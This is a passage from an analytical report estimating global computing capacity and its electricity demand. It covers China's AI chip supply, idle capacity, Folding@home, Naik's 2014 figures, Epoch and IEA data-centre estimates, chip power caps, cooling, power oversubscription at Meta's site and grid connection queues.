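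The match is very weak evidence that either estimate is accurate. Zakaria's 90% range runs from 1.8 to 4.8 million, and Corvino's assumptions allow a range at least as wide. Even if both methods were right on average, two estimates with errors that large would come within 4% of each other only about one time in fifteen, so the closeness is mostly luck. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* later said the two had converged on 2.5 to 2.8 million, a much narrower range than either supports.

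The supply count is also uncertain. More than a third of it, about 1 million H100-equivalents, is computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, which Zakaria calls "the mother of all uncertainties". He estimated smuggled chips at about 450,000 H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI estimates 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

One outside figure fits the supply count reasonably well. A reader pointed to an official speech that put China's AI computing at 1.59 million petaFLOPS at the end of 2025. If that figure is for 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, compared with the 1.8 million that Zakaria counts inside the country. This match is better evidence than Corvino's because it doesn't depend on a guess about utilisation.

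It makes more sense to use the two articles together to estimate utilisation. If China has 2.7 million H100-equivalents and needs 271,000 running continuously, its chips are working about 10% of the time. That is lower than the measurements from Alibaba and the universities suggest, so Corvino probably underestimated demand, or Zakaria overestimated supply, or both.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the number of chips from rental spending, which requires no utilisation rate. Someone who rents a chip pays for every hour, busy or not, so spending divided by price gives the number of chips. At the end of 2024 the AI company Anthropic was spending about $3.6 billion a year on computing, at an estimated $1.95 per H100-hour, which pays for about 209,000 H100-equivalents rented around the clock.

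For OpenAI, Epoch could compare this method with one based on the electrical capacity of the company's data centres. The two methods agree well for the end of 2025, at 1.64 million and 1.74 million, and fairly well for the end of 2024, at 506,000 and 384,000. Most of the error here comes from prices and from how fast spending grew within the year, and companies' accounts contain much more information about those than about how busy chips are.

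### How much idle capacity can anyone reach?

Some of the idle capacity in data centres can be used, because one company controls what runs there. Alibaba's low-priority jobs used about 39,000 chips, or 25% of its cluster, that high-priority jobs had left free. But this works only for jobs that can stop at short notice.

The length of the gaps matters too. *ModelLess* (2026), which describes a system for sharing chips among many language models, replays a week of requests to rarely used models and frees a model's chips after 60 seconds without a request. The chips were free 48% of the time. The median gap lasted only about a minute, but gaps of more than an hour made up 59% of the free time. Someone who borrowed the chips would get most of the computing in long stretches, but the owner would reclaim each chip about 99 times a day.

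Sharing can also reduce the number of chips a service needs. Alibaba has a system that lets one chip serve several language models. In a test lasting months, it cut the number of H20s needed from 1,192 to 213, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba says new pooling system cut Nvidia GPU use by 82 percent*. The models had irregular traffic, so the saving wouldn't carry over to a busy service. Sharing can also slow responses. When Lei and colleagues moved the traffic of eight chips onto four, the 95th-percentile response time rose by 80%.

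Home computers are a much harder case, and the one large test has been Folding@home, a research project started in 2000 that sends small pieces of protein simulations to volunteers' computers. In early 2020 it turned to the coronavirus, and within a few months the number of active devices rose from about 30,000 to more than a million. In April the project put its combined speed at about 2.4 exaFLOPS, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers together. Its scientists later estimated the peak more cautiously, at about 1 exaFLOPS.

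This was a great success for the project, but it used a tiny part of the world's computing capacity. AI Impacts' estimates imply that the world had around 1 to 3 × 10²¹ FLOPS of hardware in 2020. The surge reached between 0.03% and 0.24% of that, even though the cause was popular, the software was free and many people were stuck at home. For part of March, the project also had too little work ready to send out, so some volunteers' machines were idle.

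Folding@home's work suits home computers unusually well, because each machine can simulate its own piece for hours without exchanging data with the others. Training a large AI model suits them poorly, because its chips exchange results many times a minute and home internet connections are thousands of times slower than the links inside a data centre. A government that could force people to lend their computers would get far more machines than Folding@home did, but it would still have to find work that the machines could do separately.

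## How much electricity would all hardware draw at full speed?

At full speed, the world's phones, PCs, consoles and data centres would together draw roughly 325 gigawatts (GW) in 2026, about 9% of the electricity the world generates and about four times what the same machines draw now. Naik's remark that full operation would carry "prohibitive energy costs" is true of the amount of hardware he imagined, but the world had far less than that in 2014.

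### From operations to watts

The calculation needs only the speed of the hardware and its efficiency, meaning how many operations per second it does for each watt:

power = operations per second ÷ operations per second per watt

For example, a laptop that does 1 trillion operations per second and draws 50 watts has an efficiency of 20 billion FLOPS per watt. The best graphics cards of early 2014 had about the same efficiency at 32 bits. Nvidia's GTX 780 Ti was rated at about 5 trillion FLOPS and 250 watts, or about 20 billion FLOPS per watt. The smaller GTX 750 Ti, which went on sale the month Naik's notes came out, reached about 22 billion.

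The table shows how much power the estimated 2014 and 2015 stocks of hardware would draw at this efficiency and at a tenth of it. The middle row is Naik's range without the hundredfold multiplication for idle time, because his starting figures already accounted for idle time.

| Estimate of the world's hardware | FLOPS | Power at 20 billion FLOPS per watt | Power at 2 billion FLOPS per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
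| Naik, full capacity | 10²² to 10²⁴ | 500 GW to 50,000 GW | 5,000 GW to 500,000 GW |
| Naik, without the multiplication | 10²⁰ to 10²² | 5 GW to 500 GW | 50 GW to 5,000 GW |
| AI Impacts, end of 2015 | 2 × 10²⁰ to 1.5 × 10²¹ | 10 GW to 75 GW | 100 GW to 750 GW |

The world generated about 24,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2014, an average of about 2,700 GW. With good graphics cards, the low end of Naik's full-capacity range would have taken 18% of that electricity, which is not obviously impossible. The high end would have taken 18 times as much electricity as the world generated, or nearly three times the energy people used from all sources, including oil, gas and coal. AI Impacts' range would have taken between 0.4% and 3% of the world's electricity.

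The power draw ranges from trivial to absurd, depending on which estimate of the hardware stock we use. Efficiency matters less, but it still changes the result tenfold. The lower efficiency in the table is roughly that of Tianhe-2, which did 34 petaFLOPS on about 17.8 megawatts, or 1.9 billion FLOPS per watt. That figure was measured in 64-bit arithmetic, while the graphics cards' 20 billion is based on their rated speed at 32 bits.

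The range that AI Impacts derived from its $3 price also rests mostly on measured 64-bit speeds, so it should be divided by the lower, 64-bit efficiency. That gives 100 to 750 GW, or 4% to 27% of world electricity generation. Dividing by the 32-bit efficiency instead would make the result about ten times too small.

Ordinary processors are far less efficient when judged by measured speed. The Intel Core i5-4430 reached 15.7 billion FLOPS on a matrix test and has a rated power of 84 watts, which works out to about 0.2 billion FLOPS per watt. Applying that efficiency to AI Impacts' range would give a misleading 1,000 to 7,500 GW, because the range assumes the price of graphics chips. The same money spent on ordinary processors would have bought far fewer FLOPS.

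### Could the machines have drawn that much?

A machine can't draw more power than its power supply allows, so the number of machines limits the total draw, however fast they are. The world would have needed 2 billion GTX 780 Ti cards to reach 10²² FLOPS and 200 billion, or about 28 for each person alive, to reach 10²⁴.

If people had 1.5 billion PCs in 2014 and each drew 100 watts at full speed, the PCs would have drawn 150 GW in total. Allowing the same amount for servers, consoles and phones gives 300 GW, or 11% of world electricity generation. The true figure was probably lower, because many of the PCs were laptops, which draw less power.

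This ceiling also limits the world's total computing capacity. Even if all 300 GW had powered graphics cards as efficient as the GTX 780 Ti, the total would have been 6 × 10²¹ FLOPS, which is less than the bottom of Naik's range for full capacity. Most machines were much less efficient, so the real total must have been well below 6 × 10²¹. The energy problem that Naik noticed is a sign that his estimate of total capacity was too high.

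### Naik's two figures for energy

Naik put the yearly energy use of all computing at about 1 petawatt-hour (PWh), or 114 GW on average, but elsewhere in his notes he gives 20 PWh, or 2,280 GW.

Only the lower figure is plausible. People used about 20 PWh of electricity for all purposes in 2014, so the higher figure would leave nothing for lighting, motors or refrigerators. Naik probably wrote down the world's total electricity use by mistake, because the same sentence gives 4 PWh for the United States, which is that country's total electricity use.

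His figures for Google support the same conclusion. He put the company's 2012 use at 3.3 TWh, which he said was 0.3% of the energy used for computing and 0.02% of the world's energy use. Those shares imply totals of 1.1 PWh for computing and 16.5 PWh for all uses.

One petawatt-hour (1,000 TWh) may still be a little high. Naik's notes give 100 to 300 kilowatt-hours a year for a desktop and 50 to 200 for a laptop. At 150 kilowatt-hours each, 1.5 billion PCs would use 225 TWh a year, so data centres, networks and everything else would have to use the other 775 TWh.

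Even if we accept the figure of 1 PWh, it conflicts with the top of Naik's range for the computing being done in 2014, 10²² FLOPS. Doing that much on 114 GW would take 88 billion FLOPS per watt, more than four times the efficiency of the best graphics cards then on sale. At 20 billion FLOPS per watt, 114 GW supports at most 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOPS.

Power draw doesn't rise in proportion to work, so running all computers at full speed would take less electricity than a proportional estimate suggests. If computers use 114 GW, or 1 PWh a year, to do 1% of what they could, that estimate comes to 11,400 GW, about four times what the world generates, which is one simple way to arrive at Naik's remark about energy. By Naik's figures, a desktop averages 11 to 34 watts over the year, including the hours when it is off. If it draws 100 to 250 watts at full speed, running it that way all year would multiply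 its energy use by roughly 3 to 20, not 100. A server's energy use would rise by less, because it is already on all day and draws a good deal of power even when it has little to do.

### AI chips in 2026

The same calculation for today starts with AI chips, for which there are good sales data. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips the major makers had sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW. It multiplied the number of chips of each type by the chip's rated power, added up the results, and multiplied the total by 2.5 to cover facility overhead.

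Working backwards from the 30 GW total gives 12 GW for the chips themselves and 18 GW for everything around them. The makers had shipped roughly 20 million chips, so the average chip has a rated power of about 600 watts. That is plausible, because the H100 is rated at 700 watts and many of Google's chips need less.

The multiplier of 2.5 is higher than the factor of about two that Epoch has used elsewhere for whole data centres. Epoch took the 2.5 figure from a data centre full of GB200 NVL72 servers, which are racks of 72 Blackwell chips, but applied it to every chip since 2022, including older ones that sit in different servers with different cooling. With a factor of two, the total would be 24 GW.

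Epoch's 30 GW figure is the power AI chips would need if they all ran at full load at once, as Epoch states among its assumptions. It is easy to mistake for actual consumption because Epoch introduces it by asking how much power AI chips use. That reading would imply that AI chips used 263 TWh a year, more than half of the electricity that all data centres used in 2025.

Actual consumption must have been lower. If 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running, as Epoch has assumed, they would need 24 GW. At the 60% to 80% load factor Epoch usually applies to large AI sites, they would draw 14 to 19 GW on average. For comparison, peak demand is about 7 GW in New Zealand, 19 GW in the Netherlands and 31 GW in New York State, which is the closest match to Epoch's total.

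The world had added about 12 million more H100-equivalents since then by mid-2026. Most of the new capacity comes from chips like Nvidia's GB300, which is rated at about 1,400 watts and counts as 2.5 H100s, which works out to 560 watts per H100-equivalent. With Epoch's multiplier, the additional chips need about 17 GW, bringing the total to about 47 GW. The same method gives about 58 GW for the end of September.

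These newer chips also change what Naik's quantities would require. Naik cites Koomey's law, which holds that the computation a machine can do with a given amount of energy doubles about every 1.57 years. That predicts a 34-fold gain between early 2014 and the launch of the H100 eight years later. The H100 does 96 billion operations per second per watt at 32 bits, about five times as many as the GTX 780 Ti, and 2.8 trillion at 8 bits, about 140 times as many. The law therefore looks much too optimistic or much too cautious, depending on the precision. The table shows the power that H100s would need, including Epoch's facility multiplier:

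| Speed | In 32-bit operations | In 8-bit operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² per second | 260 GW | 9 GW |
| 10²⁴ per second | 26,000 GW | 880 GW |

One new 9 GW AI data centre could match the low end of Naik's range for the world's computing capacity, if the work suited 8-bit arithmetic. Matching the high end would still take about a quarter of the world's electricity.

### Data centres as a whole

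AI chips are only part of what data centres contain. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, put the capacity of all the world's data centres at about 120 GW in its World Energy Outlook 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion* reports that this figure includes AI facilities, so the power for AI chips should not be added to it.

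The IEA estimates that the 93 purpose-built AI sites it tracks by satellite have a total capacity of 17 GW, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Mint also wrongly gives this figure as the capacity of all the world's data centres. All AI chips would need 47 GW, so many of them must be in other data centres or still waiting to be installed.

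Data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That is an average draw of 55 GW. The IEA expects them to use 950 TWh in 2030. The full report, IEA (2026), rounds the 2025 figure to almost 500 TWh, slightly more than 1.5% of the world's electricity demand.

If 120 GW of data centres ran at full load for a year, they would use 1,051 TWh. Data centres used about 485 TWh in 2025, which gives a load factor of about 46%. This is slightly too low, because the 120 GW is a late-2026 figure and there were fewer data centres in 2025. If consumption grows by 17% in 2026, as it did in 2025, it will reach 567 TWh, and the load factor will be 54%.

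The IEA's forecast for 2030 implies nearly the same load factor. The agency expects another 120 GW of capacity by then and total consumption of 950 to 1,000 TWh, which works out to a load factor of 45% to 48%. So it doesn't seem to expect data centres to use their capacity much more fully than they do now, even though AI sites, which Epoch estimates have higher load factors, will make up most of the new capacity.

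The load factor is one half partly because some of the 120 GW is room for servers that haven't been installed yet. Operators fill a new building gradually, and the IEA notes that they often ask for a bigger grid connection than they need at first. If every server in the world ran at full speed, data centres would probably draw somewhat less than 120 GW.

If each of the world's roughly 80 million ordinary servers draws 500 watts at full load, and cooling and other building equipment add 50%, they need 60 GW. AI chips add 47 GW, for a total of 107 GW. This is close to 120 GW partly by luck, since the 500 watts is a guess and some of those servers are in office cupboards, but it does suggest that 120 GW is about right.

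The two sources are harder to reconcile on AI alone. The IEA expects electricity use in AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030, and Asianet Newsable reports that they will account for about 75% of the increase in total data-centre use. These figures imply that AI-focused data centres used about 175 to 195 TWh in 2025, an average of 20 to 22 GW. But all the AI chips sold by the middle of that year would have needed only about 19 GW at full load. Since chips can't average more than their full load, the IEA must be counting more than Epoch does, probably including the storage and ordinary servers in the same buildings.

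### Adding everything else

The rest of the world's computers are mostly in homes, offices and pockets. The table below combines the rough 2026 device counts used in the earlier estimate of their speed with a range of guesses for how many watts a typical device draws at full speed. It leaves out separate monitors, since they don't compute anything.

| Hardware | Number in use | Watts each at full speed | Low | Middle | High |
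|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | 5 billion | 3 / 5 / 8 | 15 GW | 25 GW | 40 GW |
| PCs, without separate graphics chips | 1.5 billion | 40 / 60 / 100 | 60 GW | 90 GW | 150 GW |
| Separate graphics chips in PCs | 400 million | 100 / 150 / 250 | 40 GW | 60 GW | 100 GW |
| Games consoles | 300 million | 60 / 100 / 180 | 18 GW | 30 GW | 54 GW |
| Data centres, including AI chips | – | – | 107 GW | 120 GW | 120 GW |
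| Total | | | 240 GW | 325 GW | 464 GW |

The world generated 32,402 TWh of electricity in 2025, an average of 3,700 GW, according to Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026). The middle estimate of the hardware's draw is 8.8% of that average, and the range is 6% to 13%. Generation is the right comparison because power stations use some electricity themselves and power lines lose more. Consumption in 2025 was about 28,600 TWh, based on forecasts in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*.

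In the middle estimate, PCs and their graphics chips would draw more power at full speed than data centres. The total is sensitive to the guesses behind it. If the average PC draws 100 watts instead of 60, the total rises by 60 GW, more than all the AI chips need. Data centres still account for more of the electricity actually consumed, because they run all day.

The table leaves out network equipment, Bitcoin miners, and the billions of small controllers in cars and appliances. Thirty billion controllers at a tenth of a watt each would add 3 GW. Bitcoin miners draw a lot of power, but they already run nearly all the time and can only mine.

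About 245 GW of the 325 GW would be new demand. Data centres averaged 55 GW in 2025. If a PC uses about 100 kilowatt-hours a year, all the PCs use 150 TWh. Charging a phone takes about 5 kilowatt-hours a year, so phones use another 25 TWh, and 30 TWh is a reasonable allowance for gaming. Together, PCs, phones and gaming average about 23 GW, which brings current demand from all computing to roughly 80 GW.

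The IEA expects the world's annual electricity consumption to grow by 2,100 TWh between 2025 and 2027, which is an average of 240 GW. Running every computer on Earth at full speed would need about that much extra electricity. That would be hard to supply at short notice, but it is far less than the 50,000 GW at the top of Naik's range.

At full speed, the world's hardware would use four times as much electricity as it does now and do much more than four times as much computing. AI chips probably do about 18% of the 8-bit operations they could, and other devices perhaps 1%. On those estimates, the world now does about 1.2 × 10²² 8-bit operations per second and could do 1.1 × 10²³, nine times as many. The increase would be larger for 32-bit operations, where home machines hold most of the capacity.

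### What would it cost?

"Prohibitive" may have meant that the electricity bill would be too high for the owners. At a round 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is less than most European homes pay, the extra 245 GW would cost about $215 billion a year. That is about a quarter of what Gartner expects the world to spend on data centre systems in 2026. In 2014, running the low end of Naik's range would have cost $440 billion a year, and the high end $44 trillion, more than half of gross world product.

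Electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI data centre. Building and equipping one costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, according to the IEA. Using a kilowatt continuously for a year costs $876, about 2% of that. An owner who has already paid for the chips has little reason to leave them idle to save electricity.

Electricity was more expensive relative to hardware for a home computer in 2014. A GTX 780 Ti cost $699, and running it continuously for a year would have used $219 of electricity, or 31% of the price. For an H100 at $25,000, a year's electricity is about $1,500 with Epoch's multiplier, or 6% of the price.

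Whether an idle machine is worth running depends on what else could do the work. The table compares the yearly cost of 1 trillion operations per second, using the same rough device figures as before. It assumes every machine reaches its rated speed, though none does. The rental price is Epoch's estimate of $1.95 an hour for late 2024.

| Machine | What the cost covers | 32-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
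| Phone | electricity | $9 | $0.90 |
| Graphics chip in a PC | electricity | $26 | $4.40 |
| PC without a graphics chip | electricity | $53 | $13 |
| H100 | electricity, with the facility | $23 | $0.80 |
| H100 | rental | $255 | $8.60 |

For 32-bit work, running a PC that someone already owns is much cheaper than renting an H100, which is why volunteers' machines made sense for Folding@home. For 8-bit work, the PC's electricity alone costs about 50% more than renting the same speed on an H100, so its owner would save money by renting part of an H100 instead.

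## What stops machines, buildings and grids from running at full power?

Every computer has a rated power, but chips, buildings and grids often can't sustain it. Chips slow down to avoid overheating, data centre operators install more equipment than their electricity supply could run at rated power, and the grids in several popular locations can't support all the sites that companies have planned there. At a well-run AI site, the limits on chips and buildings reduce the chips' speed by only about 5%. The grid matters far more, because a site without a connection may not run at all.

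### Why chips get hot

A chip contains billions of tiny switches called transistors. Each time one turns on or off, it charges or drains a small store of electric charge, which takes energy. The power this uses is:

power = capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Capacitance is how much charge the switching parts hold at a given voltage, and frequency is the number of clock ticks per second. A chip that switches 100 nanofarads of capacitance on every tick, at 1 volt and 2 billion ticks a second, uses 200 watts. At 0.8 volts and 1.6 billion ticks a second, it uses about 102 watts, so it runs 20% slower on roughly half the power. Engineers can lower voltage and frequency together because a slower chip works at a lower voltage.

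A chip's power draw depends on which of its parts switch, so even the numbers in a calculation affect it. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues, 2026) reports that the draw of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips could differ by up to 100 watts between random numbers and constant ones.

For about thirty years, smaller transistors did not make chips hotter. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained why: if the voltage shrinks along with the transistor, the heat from each square millimetre stays the same. The table shows what happens when a transistor shrinks to 70% of its former width:

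| | Voltage also falls to 70% | Voltage stays, clock speeds up | Voltage and clock both stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Voltage squared | 0.49 | 1 | 1 |
| Frequency | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 0.49 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Area per transistor | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Heat per unit of area | 1 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

By the mid-2000s, chips could no longer follow the first column. Voltages had fallen to about 1 volt, and below that, transistors leak a lot of current even when they are off. Chip designers then stopped raising clock speeds, which moved them from the second column to the third. Even in the third column, heat per unit of area rises about 40% with each generation. If cooling doesn't improve, only 70% of the chip can run at full speed after one generation and 49% after two. Engineers call the rest, which has to run slowly or stay off, dark silicon.

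The best-known forecast of this problem, *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* (Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues, 2011), predicted that 21% of a chip of fixed size would have to stay off in the generation due in 2012, and more than half a few generations later. The forecast covered general-purpose processors with a fixed power budget, and designers have since got around part of the problem. They raised the power budget, from 250 watts for a top graphics card in 2014 to 700 watts for an H100 and about 1,400 for a GB300. They also used the spare area for specialised circuits that do more work per watt, such as those that multiply matrices in 8 bits. A phone's processor has separate circuits for graphics, video and AI, which are rarely all busy at once, so adding up the rated speeds of all the circuits on a chip overstates what the chip can do.

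An H100's main chip has an area of about 8 square centimetres and gives off roughly 600 watts of heat. That is about 75 watts per square centimetre, compared with about 8 for a ring on an electric hob.

### Phones and laptops

A phone has no fan, so its heat has to leave through a case that stays cool enough to hold. Most phones can get rid of only a few watts for long, so they reach their advertised speeds in short bursts and then slow down as they warm up. At 5 watts, a phone would also empty its battery in three or four hours, so it would have to stay plugged in, and charging adds more heat. Battery wear can also limit speed. In 2017 Apple admitted that it had slowed older iPhones because their worn batteries could no longer supply peak power.

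Laptop processors are specified to reach full power only in bursts. Intel gives its Core i7-1360P, a common laptop processor from 2023, a base power of 28 watts and a maximum of 64 watts. If voltage and frequency fall together, power varies with the cube of the speed, so at 28 watts the processor should run at about three-quarters of its burst speed. A thin laptop with a weak fan may run slower. Desktops and consoles have bigger fans and mains power, and can usually stay near full speed for as long as the owner tolerates the noise.

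The count of the world's hardware uses peak speeds for phones. If phones could sustain only half their peak (a guess), the 8-bit capacity of everything other than AI chips would fall from 4.6 × 10²² to about 3.4 × 10²² operations per second.

### What a power cap costs an AI chip

The owner of an AI chip can set a power cap, a limit in watts that the chip stays under by slowing its clock. Multiplying large matrices slows down with the clock because it keeps the arithmetic circuits busy. Programs that spend most of their time waiting for data from memory slow down less, because memory has its own clock.

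Ujeniya and colleagues capped their chips at 200 to 700 watts in 100-watt steps and ran each basic test 50 times per chip. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) covers Nvidia's newer Blackwell cards running a language model. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe how Meta manages the power of 83,000 Blackwell-generation GB200 chips, each rated at 1,200 watts. Their figures for lost speed come from simulations of training.

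| Chip and work | Cap lowered | Speed lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, multiplying 64-bit matrices | 700 to 500 W | about 17% | Ujeniya and colleagues |
| H100, moving data to and from memory | 700 to 200 W | none | Ujeniya and colleagues |
| Blackwell card, one request to a reasoning model | 600 to 400 W | none | *Where Does the Energy Go?* |
| Blackwell card, one request to a reasoning model | 600 to 300 W | 68% | *Where Does the Energy Go?* |
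| GB200, training a large model (simulated) | 1,200 to 1,000 W | 5% | Ardestani and colleagues |
| GB200, training a large model (simulated) | 1,200 to 900 W | 12% | Ardestani and colleagues |

Even in the first row, the worst case for a modest power cap, cutting the chip's power by 29% slows it by only 17%. The cube rule predicts an 11% slowdown. The actual loss is larger because about 100 watts go to the chip's memory, which keeps running at the same speed.

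Some power caps have no effect because the chip never reaches them. The Blackwell card drew about 420 watts while answering a single request, so a limit of 500 or 600 watts changed nothing. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) makes the same point about light workloads in general. H100s behave similarly when generating text, and *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025) reports no loss of throughput at 400 watts.

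A power cap that is too low can greatly increase both running time and energy use. At 300 watts, the Blackwell card took about three times as long to handle a single request, and the whole system used 2.5 times as much energy per token because everything around the chip had to stay on for longer. But when the same system handled four requests a second, 300 watts was the most efficient setting, by about 4%. The best cap for a chip therefore depends on its workload. A chip can also draw more power than its cap allows. With a 200-watt cap, the H200 still drew about 250 watts in the memory test.

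### Getting heat out of the building

Nearly all the electricity a chip draws turns into heat, which the building has to remove. Most data centres have done this by blowing cold air through the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. In 2020 a rack of Nvidia's AI chips drew about 13 kilowatts, according to the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026). A Blackwell rack draws about 130 kilowatts, and Nvidia has announced 600-kilowatt racks.

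Air can't remove heat fast enough from the most power-dense racks. If the air warms by 15°C, a 13-kilowatt rack needs about 0.7 cubic metres of it a second, and a 130-kilowatt rack needs about 7, enough to replace all the air in a small bedroom every four seconds. For the same temperature rise, water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat as an equal volume of air, so about 3 litres of water a second, warming by 10°C, would cool the bigger rack. The newest AI chips are therefore cooled by liquid running through metal plates on top of them.

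An older building may have no pipes to take the liquid away. Meta's site had only air cooling, so its engineers stood two cabinets of radiators and fans beside each rack of chips. They also put 36 chips in each rack instead of 72. A group of 72 chips therefore takes up six cabinets, compared with one in Nvidia's standard design.

Cooling also uses power that the chips could otherwise use, and it needs the most in hot weather. For short periods in the summer of 2025, cooling at Meta's site may have needed more power than the planners had set aside for it. If a building can't remove enough heat, the chips slow down.

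### More machines than the supply can feed

Few machines ever draw their rated power, so a building with enough supply to run every machine at its rating would leave much of that supply unused. Fan, Weber and Barroso (2007) made the first large-scale measurements of this in *Power Provisioning for a Warehouse-sized Computer*, tracking the power use of up to 15,000 Google servers for about six months.

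One type of server had a nameplate power of 251 watts, which was the sum of the worst-case draw of each part plus losses in the power supply. The most that Google's engineers could make it draw was 145 watts. Servers also rarely all peaked at the same time, so a group's peak was lower than the sum of its servers' real peaks. The difference was 7% to 16% for clusters of thousands of servers running well-tuned programs, and almost 40% for whole data centres. If every server's nameplate overstated its real peak by as much as that one did, a data centre with enough supply to match the nameplate total would never use more than about 35% of it.

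Unused power capacity is expensive because building it costs far more than a year's electricity. Fan and colleagues put the cost of a data centre at $10 to $20 for each watt it can supply to its computers, and the cost of electricity at about 80 cents per watt per year. They proposed installing more machines than the supply could feed if all of them peaked at once, which operators call oversubscription. The data centre blog Perspectives compares this to an airline selling more tickets than it has seats. If the machines' actual combined peak is 40% below their theoretical peak, an operator could install about two-thirds more servers on the same supply.

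Power caps make this safe, since they can slow the machines in the rare moments when too many are busy. Circuit breakers give the operator a little time. According to Ardestani and colleagues, a panel that feeds several racks may tolerate a 10% overload for 17 minutes but cut the power within a minute at a 40% overload. At Meta's site, software called Dimmer averages power readings over seven seconds and lowers the caps once the load reaches 97% of the limit. If the servers lose contact with Dimmer, they return to a setting that is safe for the whole site.

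Meta used oversubscription from the start of its planning. If every part of one of its racks drew its maximum, the rack would need 72 kilowatts, but Meta budgeted 49. The site has about 2,300 of these racks, which at their maximum would draw 166 megawatts. That is more than the 150 megawatts the site nominally has for all its computing equipment, including storage and networking. Meta also capped each chip well below its rating, because a larger number of slower chips does more work in total. These are the planners' projections for the site:

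| Chips | Number the site can hold | Speed of each (H100 = 1) | Speed of the site (H100s = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 at 700 W | 108,000 | 1 | 1 |
| GB200 at 1,200 W | 74,000 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| GB200 at 960 W | 86,000 | 2.4 | 1.9 |

Capping the GB200s at 960 watts makes the site about 11% faster than running them at 1,200 watts. Meta installed about 83,000, partly because its network switches couldn't connect more. Tests on the real racks then showed some spare power capacity, and Meta raised the cap to 1,020 watts.

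Between 5% and 10% of the power is still stranded on switchboards that don't need it, because the equipment doesn't divide evenly among them. Moving racks of chips to fix this would mean re-laying a great deal of optical fibre. Raising power caps only where there is spare power doesn't help a large training job either, because the chips work in step and the fastest have to wait for the slowest.

Meta's figures also help check facility overhead. The site's 60 main switchboards can carry about 180 megawatts, including cooling. The site could have held 74,000 chips at their full rating, which would have drawn 89 megawatts, so it needs about twice the rated power of its chips. This supports the factor of two that Epoch AI normally uses, rather than the 2.5 in its estimate for all the world's AI chips. With a factor of two, the AI chips sold by mid-2026 would need about 38 gigawatts (GW) at full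 load instead of 47.

### Do AI sites run near full load anyway?

Companies build AI sites to keep them busy, so oversubscription seems to matter little in training clusters, though more in inference clusters. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites research which found that a training cluster's power supply could feed only about 3% more machines, because all the chips peak together. The figure for inference clusters was about 21%, because their chips peak at different times. The US Electric Power Research Institute found that the large cloud companies' data centres it examined used 75% of their grid connection on average over a year, while smaller data centres that rent out space used 57%.

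But "full load" at these sites means the full capacity of the electrical supply. Meta's site can reach that with its chips at 85% of their rated power. Other measurements show a similar gap between rated and actual power. One study cited in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* found that servers with eight H100s peaked at 8.4 kilowatts in training, 18% below their 10.2-kilowatt rating. According to *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025), estimates of training power based on rated power differ from measured power by 27% to 37%.

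So a site like Meta's could run all its chips at once if they ran about 5% slower. But if every server had work to do, an ordinary data centre filled to the limit that Fan and colleagues found could run only about 60% of them at full power.

### When the chips all pause at once

When thousands of chips train a large model, they compute at the same time, stop to exchange results, and start again, so their power draw rises and falls together. The IEA reports that the load in AI data centres repeatedly swings by more than half of the centres' rated capacity within a second. In one documented case, a block of a data centre went from 6 to 30 megawatts in a quarter of a second.

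Power stations can't follow changes this fast. A gas turbine derived from a jet engine takes about five minutes to reach full output after starting, and can then change its output by about half its capacity per minute.

The timing of power swings matters as well as their size. In a large grid, generators in one region naturally speed up slightly while those in another slow down, then the reverse, in cycles of roughly one to ten seconds. A training step can take about as long, so a cluster's power use can rise and fall in time with the grid's swings and make them grow. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) calculates that 100,000 H100s going from idle to full power in step would change the load on the grid by about 67 megawatts. This is an illustration and probably a worst case. Meta's measurements show that the chips are a few milliseconds out of step,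 which smooths the total a little.

Some operators smooth the load with batteries and capacitors. Meta also tried a cheaper method, filling the pauses in training with useless arithmetic. This filler can make a chip draw nearly 800 watts, but real work takes priority when it needs the circuits. Meta found that the filler removed the power pulses caused by training across the whole site and slowed the real work by less than 3%.

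A data centre can have a high load factor partly because its chips are doing calculations that nobody needs. An estimate of useful computation based on electricity use would include those calculations too.

### Why grids make customers wait

Companies sell the internet's capacity many times over, as Hilbert and López showed, and heavy demand usually just slows connections. But on a power grid, generators have to match demand from second to second. If demand exceeds supply, the operator has to cut off some customers quickly or risk a regional blackout. So before connecting a large site, the operator studies whether the grid's lines, transformers and power stations could safely carry the extra load. Applicants wait in a connection queue during the study, then wait for any new equipment the grid needs.

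AI companies can build much faster than grids can. The IEA gives these typical times:

| What the site needs | How long it takes |
|---|---|
| The data centre itself | 1 to 2 years |
| Transformers, which change the voltage | 2 to 3 years |
| Gas turbines | about 5 years |
| A grid connection | up to 5 to 10 years in many places |

Long-distance power lines take three to five times as long to build as a large data centre, according to Tom's Hardware.

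In Texas, the queue of large customers asking to connect to the grid, mostly data centres, grew from about 63 GW in December 2024 to 130 GW by April 2025 and over 230 GW by January 2026. The state's highest recorded demand is 85 GW.
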